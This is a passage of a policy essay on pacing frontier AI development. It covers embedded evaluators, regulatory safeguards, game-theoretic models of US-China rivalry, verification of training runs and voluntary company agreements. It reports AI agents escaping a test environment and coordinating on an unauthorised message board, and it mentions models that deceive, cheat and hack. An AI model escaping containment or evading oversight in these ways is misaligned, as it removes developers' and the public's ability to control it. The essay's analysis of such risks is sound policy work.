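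Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to make the bank fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Embedded AI evaluators can't order companies to fix anything, so their warnings could easily go unresolved too.

### Safeguards a law could include

A legislature could keep the close access of embedded evaluators and remove most of the company's power over them:

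1. **A compulsory levy.** Frontier developers would pay into a fund that an independent board controls. On its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would pay about $67 million a year at a rate of 0.1%, close to the $71 million in commitments that METR raised from donors in six months.
2. **Appointment by the board.** The board would assign evaluators and publish its reasons if it dismissed one. A company could object to an evaluator with a stake in a rival, but could not choose its own.
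3. **Back-checks.** A second team would repeat a random share of the factual checks and the tests that have clear results. Evaluators whose work repeatedly failed would lose their licences.
4. **Outside control of redactions.** A government agency would receive the full report and settle disputes over what the public may read. The company would have to justify each redaction as a trade secret or a security risk.
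5. **Limits on personal and commercial ties.** Evaluators could not own shares in a frontier developer or sell its products. Lead evaluators would move to another company every few years, and would have to wait a year before taking a job at one they had evaluated. US law already imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners.
6. **A deadline for a response.** The agency would have to act on a serious finding or explain publicly why it had not, so that warnings could not pile up as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

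These measures have drawbacks. Rotating evaluators wastes some of what they learn about a company's systems, and restrictions on later jobs will deter some skilled people. The ban on other business would immediately exclude Accenture, which few organisations could replace. A legislature could give existing evaluators perhaps two years to comply and spend the levy's first proceeds on building up new ones.

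## Why rivalry between nations makes regulation hard

A legislature can make developers under its jurisdiction pay a levy, admit evaluators or delay a model, but it has much less power over developers abroad. A country that restrains its own companies therefore bears most of the cost, while people everywhere share the benefit. Suppose a testing law costs a country $10 billion and prevents $30 billion in expected harm, only $8 billion of it within the country's borders. The country loses $2 billion by passing the law, even though the world as a whole gains $20 billion.

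The country may also lose ground to a rival that passes no such law. American politicians usually mean this when they warn that regulation would let China win. The warning applies to some rules more than others. A law that makes developers guard their models' weights against theft protects a country's lead, so a government could sensibly pass it alone. Pacing is the hardest case, because it deliberately slows development.

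### The game between two states

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma can ask a government to punish whichever of them races, but two governments have no such authority above them. However, if both governments fear that a rushed AI project could end in disaster, each may prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They are then in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and each prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. The payoffs in this table are invented, with the first state's score listed first.

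| | Second state restrains its companies | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains its companies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First state races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the first state believes the second will hold back with probability p, restraint yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only when p is above two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. Two governments that both want restraint can end up racing because each is only 60% sure the other will hold back.

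If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible value of p. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, getting 5 instead of 4. More trust therefore can't solve the problem, but a penalty for racing can. A penalty above 1 turns the situation back into an assurance game, and one above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than 50% confident of its rival's restraint. No world government exists to impose a fine, so states would have to penalize each other, for example by cutting off trade.

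### Beliefs about danger and the value of a lead

Which game two states are in depends partly on what their leaders believe, even when the technology is the same. Each state gets 4 from mutual restraint. A state that races alone gets that 4, plus whatever a lead is worth to it, minus the extra risk of disaster. If it values the lead at 3 and subtracts 4 for the extra risk, it ends up with 3, as in the table. If it subtracts only 2 for the risk, it ends up with 5, and restraint is never the better choice. A government that sees less danger would also mind mutual racing less, which makes racing even more attractive.

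President Trump's public remarks are closer to the second set of beliefs. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues American laboratories must keep their lead so that they can counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

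Statements like these are weak evidence of what a government believes. A state that planned to race would also have a reason to talk about danger and cooperation, because it would benefit if its rival held back. Test results that both governments trusted would be more useful than speeches, because they could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is a modest step, but governments that run the same tests are more likely to get the same results.

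The size of the lead also affects how risky it is to slow down. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If one side were hopelessly behind, the other could slow down without much risk, but in a close race both sides think a few months could decide the outcome.

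### What inspectors could see

In an assurance game, verification can give a government enough confidence to hold back, even if inspections are imperfect, as long as they catch enough violations. Suppose a government is 50% sure that its rival is keeping a promise to hold back, and must be more than two-thirds sure to hold back itself. If inspectors would catch a secret training run 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing raises the government's confidence to about 83%, and it holds back. If they would catch only 40% of secret runs, finding nothing raises its confidence to 62.5%, and it still races.

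| | What outsiders could observe | What a state could hide | What inspection would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Output and sales of a few manufacturers | Smuggled chips and undeclared domestic production | How much computing power the armed forces have |
| **Data centres** | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small sites, capacity rented abroad, and what the chips are doing | Locations and layouts that would help an attacker |
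| **Training runs** | Developers' records and samples of the weights | Small runs and better training methods | The weights and methods themselves |

Chips are the easiest place to start, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors could count them at the factory and track them to data centres. This gets harder as China builds its own supply chain, and smugglers have already got restricted Nvidia chips into the country.

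Satellites can find the largest data centres, but a dangerous model may not need one. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier cost estimates, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish it in under ten months while drawing roughly 15 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a commercial data centre. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less computation than that. An agreement that relied on spotting very large data centres would miss such models.

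The chips may also be in a third country. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes Chinese companies that rented advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. Inspectors who could visit only the United States and China would have missed that training.

It is harder still to learn what a known group of chips is doing. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

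1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors compare a sample of the chips' records with the log, and repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same weights.

The method would work best for long pretraining runs, which were the main source of progress when Shavit wrote. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time attempting problems. From outside, a data centre doing this can look a lot like one answering customers' questions. Counting chips as they leave the factory also wouldn't reveal better training methods.

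Inspection can make a state less secure even when nobody cheats. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. For many weapons, no arrangement does both. AI could be especially difficult to monitor because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the technology the agreement was meant to control. Engineers may be able to design equipment that tells inspectors only whether a training run broke the rules, but both governments would have to trust it.

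Amodei has no detailed answer to the problem of verification between rival nations. In September he called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying commitments to pacing, but on global coordination he said only that governments should take the difficulty of verification seriously. The Chinese government is unlikely to be reassured by evaluators that American companies choose, and the US government is unlikely to let Chinese officials work inside Anthropic.

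Governments sometimes sign agreements they can't verify. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

### Why broad agreements are often shallow

When a government learns through verification that another state has cheated, somebody still has to respond. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, notes that states can refuse to sign a treaty or leave one they have signed. He argues that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He set out this theory in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) and developed it in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

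A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. A country that holds back loses 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. No country holds back alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If all ten hold back, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15.

Suppose three countries sign a treaty. Each member gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the other two would each get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they quit too and everyone gets nothing. This threat is believable, so all three stay. But a fourth country would get only 8 − 5 = 3 by joining, compared with 6 by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves less than a third of the possible gain.

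Negotiators who want all ten signatures have to reduce what the treaty requires until countries lose almost nothing by complying. For example, each country might agree to publish reports it would have published anyway. Every country then signs and complies, but very little changes, so high compliance can be a sign of a weak treaty.

Barrett's work also suggests two solutions. The first is to restrict trade with countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, did this for trade in those chemicals, and Barrett argues that it made staying out costly once enough countries had joined. The second is a treaty with few members, which can work when few countries cause the problem. Only the United States and China have developers close to the frontier, and in Barrett's model a group of two is small enough to sustain an agreement. Suppose a country that holds back loses 5,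 but its restraint benefits both countries by 3 each. If both hold back, each gains 6 and loses 5, which leaves it ahead by 1. Neither gains by leaving, because the other would then stop too and both would end up with 0. A demanding agreement between those two countries would probably do more for pacing than a mild one with a hundred signatures.

### The Paris Call and the UN

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, organised by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026, fits Barrett's account of broad agreements fairly well. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, lists nine countries, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* instead lists six countries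 and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent joined the meeting, according to cash.ch's German-language report *KI-Risiken*, so the United States had been invited.

The signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with warnings about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or penalties.

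One stricter sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised. The strength of that commitment depends on the authorities, and in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, no federal agency has set binding safety standards for frontier models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. That may be too harsh on the shared test results, since a standard format would make companies' claims easier to compare even without enforcement.

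Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN framework would have the widest membership, so it would face Barrett's problem most severely. It might be most useful for settling common definitions and testing standards, which a smaller group of countries could then make binding on each other.

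Trump had ruled out anything stronger four days earlier. In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* and VOA. Bloomberg quotes him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist", which would extend his objection to strict domestic laws.

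### The US–China incident hotline

The United States and China did reach a narrower agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks, and the governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report.

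According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, either government could use the proposed hotline to warn the other about an AI agent that had escaped control anywhere in the world, or to explain that something its own systems had done was an accident and not an attack. The agreement can enforce itself because both sides want to avoid war and neither has to slow its AI development, but this also means it does little about the race between them.

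Even a hotline requires some regulation at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thinks one likely reason to use the hotline is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. But the United States has no federal reporting requirement of this kind, and California decided that its own reporting law didn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face. If a similar attack hit a Chinese hospital, Washington might learn of it only if the AI company chose to report it. It therefore makes little sense to delay domestic rules until there is an agreement with China, because the agreement can't work properly without them.

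Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Because the promise is unwritten and covers secret military systems, it would be very hard to verify.

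### What Chinese officials and media say

Chinese officials publicly favour cooperation. Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers met in Beijing on 25 November and backed stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN (聯合新聞網, *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*).

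*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a China Economic Net commentary republished by 千龙网, calls on both countries to abandon zero-sum thinking and use the dialogue to prevent malicious uses of AI, improve risk assessment and build global rules. It also says technology and trade barriers only raise the cost of innovation and hold back both countries' industries. The cooperation it describes would therefore include easier access to technology as well as safety work, but not a slowdown in AI development.

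China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, was openly hostile to Amodei's call for pacing and the support it got from Altman and Musk. It described them as a coordinated response to Chinese competition and American regulatory pressure, meant "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The paper wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". It also accused the companies of seeking favourable policies at home and trying to keep investors enthusiastic.

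Amodei's own words partly support this charge. In his September essay, he says pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and in November he again proposed coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, that could easily look like an offer to preserve America's lead. But the charge of exclusion is unfair, since coordination with China is the third step of his plan. Slowing American companies would by itself help Chinese ones catch up, so pacing could slow China's advance only if combined with the chip controls or if China accepted limits too.

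China Daily speaks for a government with an interest in weaker controls, so its account of American motives needs as much checking as Amodei's account of his own. But in the same article, it accepted that the risks are real and said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards authority and its internet regulator have warned that AI may develop beyond human control.

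China also restrains its own companies. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required developers of many public services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this is political censorship, which does nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. But the rules still weaken the claim that any American regulation would let an unregulated China win the AI race.

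### Who benefits from the China argument

People use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Some say the United States shouldn't slow its companies with rules. Sacks, for example, predicted that American models would wait for tests while China moved ahead. Others want the United States to slow China's companies by denying them chips. Amodei cites the rivalry as a reason both to reject a pause and to keep export controls.

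American developers can profit from having fewer domestic rules, which saves them money, or from export controls, which hold back their competitors. Export controls are an unusually clear case of raising rivals' costs, because a ban on selling advanced chips to China burdens Chinese developers and costs American developers almost nothing. Chinese developers are a real commercial threat, since Tom's Hardware reports that many users have switched to cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips, so its objections to the controls aren't neutral either.

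The controls leave gaps for licensed sales and for chips rented in third countries. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. Late in 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on the rentals, which Beijing called "economic coercion".

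Export controls have mixed effects in the game between states. They can lower China's payoff from racing while the United States holds back, perhaps from 5 to 3, which would make restraint worth considering. A longer American lead would also make it safer for the United States to slow down. But the controls raise the American payoff from racing while China holds back, and they give China a reason to doubt that the United States will ever show restraint.

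A penalty for racing also has to end when the racing stops, or it gives the other side no reason to change. The current controls apply whatever China does about safety. Washington could offer more chips in return for inspections, but it couldn't take them back if China later broke the deal. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the data centre's owner can monitor its use and switch it off. The new restrictions reduce that access, though they may still be justified, since a customer keeps the model it has trained even after losing access to the chips.

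One way to examine both arguments is to ask what would change the speaker's mind. Someone who opposes domestic rules only because of China should welcome the same rules if China adopted them too. Trump has rejected international regulation, so it is hard to see which rules he would accept on those terms. Someone who supports chip controls only for safety should be willing to relax them in return for verified restraint. Amodei's phrase about holding the line suggests he isn't offering this now, though he could reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to verify restraint.

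### Whether one large market can regulate alone

The European Union provides the strongest evidence against waiting for an international agreement. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market often follows that market's rules everywhere, because making two versions of a product costs more. This happens only if the company can't afford to leave the market and can't easily make a separate version for it.

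The EU's AI Act meets these conditions in part. It covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it requires their developers to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Tests done for the EU also serve users elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with these duties, but Meta refused. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

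Companies can still keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta made its Llama models that handle images as well as text available elsewhere but withheld them from European customers, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation.

The Act has less power over what happens before a sale, because it excludes most research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market. The exact limits of that exclusion are open to argument, but it makes the Act a poor tool for controlling a model that a company uses only inside a laboratory in California. The EU also cannot set the pace of development. If it delayed a model's release in Europe for 90 days, the developer could use the model during that time to build the next one. The EU's postponement of the duties for high-risk systems after pressure from companies suggests that rivalry affects it too.

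The United States could do more alone, because most of the leading developers train their models there or are subject to its courts. It could require testing, incident reports and protection against theft without giving up much of its lead. It could even impose Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help build the next one. If the lead over China is six months, a single 90-day wait would use up at most half of it, since the developer could keep making progress by other means. A second wait might use up the rest, and after that the United States would need some assurance about China or would have to accept falling behind.

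## Cooperation between companies when states do not act

Frontier developers could also slow down by agreement among themselves, without waiting for Congress or a treaty with China. The case for this has four premises:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe soon, perhaps within a year or two.
2. Legislatures and diplomats will probably take longer than that to act.
3. Only a few companies set the pace at the frontier.
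4. Those companies could make an agreement, and keep it, before governments act.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that danger is near comes mostly from AI systems escaping control. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 AI agents got out of their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had been training models with access to the board for months and noticed this only after the attack, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

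Forecasts of when such systems could do serious damage are much less reliable. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, fitted a straight line to past release dates and projected a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. In early December 2026 the leading developers were still releasing models weeks apart, though Hammond had suspected that they would keep many later models private. The argument doesn't depend on an exact date, only on a serious chance that the danger will arrive before the law does.

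Governments have been slow to pass federal laws and treaties. Amodei wrote in June that even the early government actions he welcomed were at least a year behind the technology. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for pacing in September, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". But officials can stop a model quickly when they want to, although Washington has no settled rule about when to do this. After the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, the administration also made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reports.

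Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate frontier AI. If so, an agreement between them could delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability. It would do less to slow the capability's spread, since open models trail closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The hardest premise to defend is that companies can agree faster than governments. On 30 November, eleven weeks after their chief executives had both endorsed pacing, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals and still disagreed about how to measure capability. Any time they gained would also have to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers can study how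 current models deceive, cheat and hack. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much progress alignment researchers would make in an extra year.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, worked out much of the theory in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start by asking why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. They answer that customers, courts and regulators penalize carelessness. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators know less than the companies do. As a result, developers may be less careful than they would all prefer to be.

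Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The examples in the right-hand column follow their discussion.

| Condition | Meaning | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Openness about plans and decisions |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
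| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if others race | Shared solutions to safety problems |
| Low advantage | Racing against careful rivals gains little | Fines and lawsuits |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all race | Better evidence about the risks |

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. In the one-round race between two companies described earlier, no amount of trust makes caution the better choice. Suppose customers avoid any developer that is less careful than its competitors, so that racing against a careful rival yields 2 instead of 5. A company should then be careful if it is more than 50% sure its rival will be. If shared safety tools also raise the payoff of a careful company facing a racer from 0 to 0.5, it needs to be only 33% sure.

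Askell and colleagues propose four strategies:

- correct false beliefs about AI's risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict;
- work together on research and engineering problems, including safety;
- open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps so that no single step makes cheating very tempting;
- reward high safety standards and punish low ones, through reputation, money, law or early access to new computing hardware.

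Companies could agree on a minimum level of safety work and still compete to build the better product. Amodei's plan goes further than most of the 2019 proposals because it would also limit how fast the product improves.

Askell and colleagues say little about how to write such an agreement, which is an obvious gap in the paper. They admit that they treat companies as either cooperating or defecting, when a real company can do some of both, break a promise unintentionally, or disagree about what it promised. They cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify.

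### When an agreement lasts

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep a promise even if no court enforces it, because cheating now can lose them their rivals' cooperation later. Suppose two developers each earn 3 per period while both keep their promise. A company that cheats earns 5 per period until its rival finds out. The agreement then breaks down for good, and both earn 1 per period. Let δ be how much a company values earnings in the next period relative to earnings now. At δ = 0.9, it values 1 next period the same as 0.9 now.

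If the rival finds out after one period, the cheater gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later period. If the cheater values each period δ times as much as the one before it, those losses are worth 2δ ÷ (1 − δ) today, which is at least 2 when δ is at least 0.5. The agreement therefore holds if both companies value the next period at least half as much as the present one.

If cheating takes two periods to detect, the cheater collects the extra 2 twice, and its losses start later. The agreement now holds only if δ² is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

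| Periods needed to detect cheating | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |

Faster detection discourages cheating because a company that cheats benefits for less time and is punished sooner. This is the best argument for putting embedded evaluators in place before the companies agree on any limits. An evaluator who can read the training logs might notice a forbidden run in days, while a rival might learn of it only when the resulting model goes on sale.

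Ending cooperation permanently is a harsh punishment if the accusation might be wrong. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' message board for months, so a company could easily break a safety standard by accident. Partners could forgive a breach after a while, but this weakens the threat. If they resumed cooperation after two periods of punishment, the required discount factor δ would rise from 0.5 to about 0.62, even if breaches were detected after one period.

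All of this assumes that the rival can still retaliate. Suppose that cheating also gives a company some chance of getting so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and that it then earns 5 in every period from then on. At δ = 0.9, the agreement fails once that chance exceeds about 44%. If the chance is 50% or more, the agreement fails however patient the companies are. Recursive self-improvement, in which a developer's models build better models, could create such a lead. Askell and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that very rapid progress might make AI development more like a game played only once.

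An agreement would therefore be most likely to break down when the companies needed it most. It would be better to make the agreement before any company thinks it is close to winning, and to cover the use of AI to build AI, which is the most likely source of an unbeatable lead. Companies would also have less reason to cheat if the winner's own system might escape its control, because the prize for cheating would then be worth much less than 5.

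In a statement that thezvi quotes, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says the situation is now so dangerous that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks a company should stop work on new capabilities even if it stops alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. In August thezvi wasn't yet persuaded, but had become much less sure.

### Two public appeals

Employees of frontier AI companies published a letter in July asking the US government to act, though the letter is often read as a call for the companies to make a pact. They wrote that each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

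Support for the letter was uneven across companies. In an early count reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn figures for workforce size. Several senior researchers at Meta signed, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent.

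The letter was also less of an employee revolt than it looked. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories were chief scientists and co-founders with a large say in how fast their companies move. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the text understated the danger. The cautious wording probably attracted more signatures, but it committed the signatories to very little.

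On 3 September, five state legislators called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The laboratories would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. The legislators, two from New York, two from Illinois and one from California, sponsored the three state laws they consider the strongest so far.

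It is striking that the state legislators, who write laws, asked companies to act first. They said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond, and that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted the companies to hold back until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but didn't say how anyone would measure that. They spoke for themselves, not their legislatures, and no state legislator can exempt a company from federal competition law.

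### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan nine days later. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

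The middle step is the one that would bind competitors to each other. Holland & Knight's guide describes two forms it could take. Under a system of checkpoints, a model that showed a given ability, such as breaking into software at a certain success rate, would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could continue training or release it. Companies could also directly limit the inputs to progress: computing power, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

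A limit on computing power would be the easiest of these limits to measure, but it would miss efficiency gains. A limit on using AI to build AI would address the danger most directly, but it is very hard to define. Axios reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in June, so a rule against AI assistance would stop nearly all the company's work, including work on safety. A checkpoint avoids this problem because it tests the resulting system without restricting how companies build it, but the companies would first have to agree on the tests.

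Amodei thinks regulation would pace AI better than a private agreement. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". For some kinds of coordination, he wants the government to mediate or grant an antitrust waiver.

In a statement quoted by Thomas, Anthropic also says it would expect to slow or pause its work if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This conditional promise resembles the strategy that sustains an agreement in a repeated game, where each company cooperates as long as the others do. It is much weaker as a way to start an agreement, because no company will slow down if each is waiting for the others to do so first.

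Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

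### How the other companies responded

OpenAI gave the most concrete response. Altman agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to let in independent evaluators. A day later, he said the work needn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months later.

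OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already gone further than Altman in some ways. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction of Amodei's essay was correct but the details needed work, and he pointed to his own plan for a standards body. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities, as Outlook India reports in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a very different agreement, because it would keep better models from customers while letting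 each laboratory use them to build the next ones, which is Amodei's greatest worry.

Meta had committed in 2025 to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this commitment to Mark Zuckerberg in August, in a letter asking Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. But the commitment depends on Meta's assessment of its own models and does not oblige Meta to match any other company's pace.

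None of these statements committed a company to a joint limit on the rate of progress, but OpenAI's promise on evaluators shows that one company can influence another without an agreement. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't check that account, but the mechanism is plausible for measures that attract staff and cost little. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company could lose customers.

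### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to police themselves, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers later adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members of their trade association to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

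Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They used the public register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a poor performer can join for the reputation and change very little.

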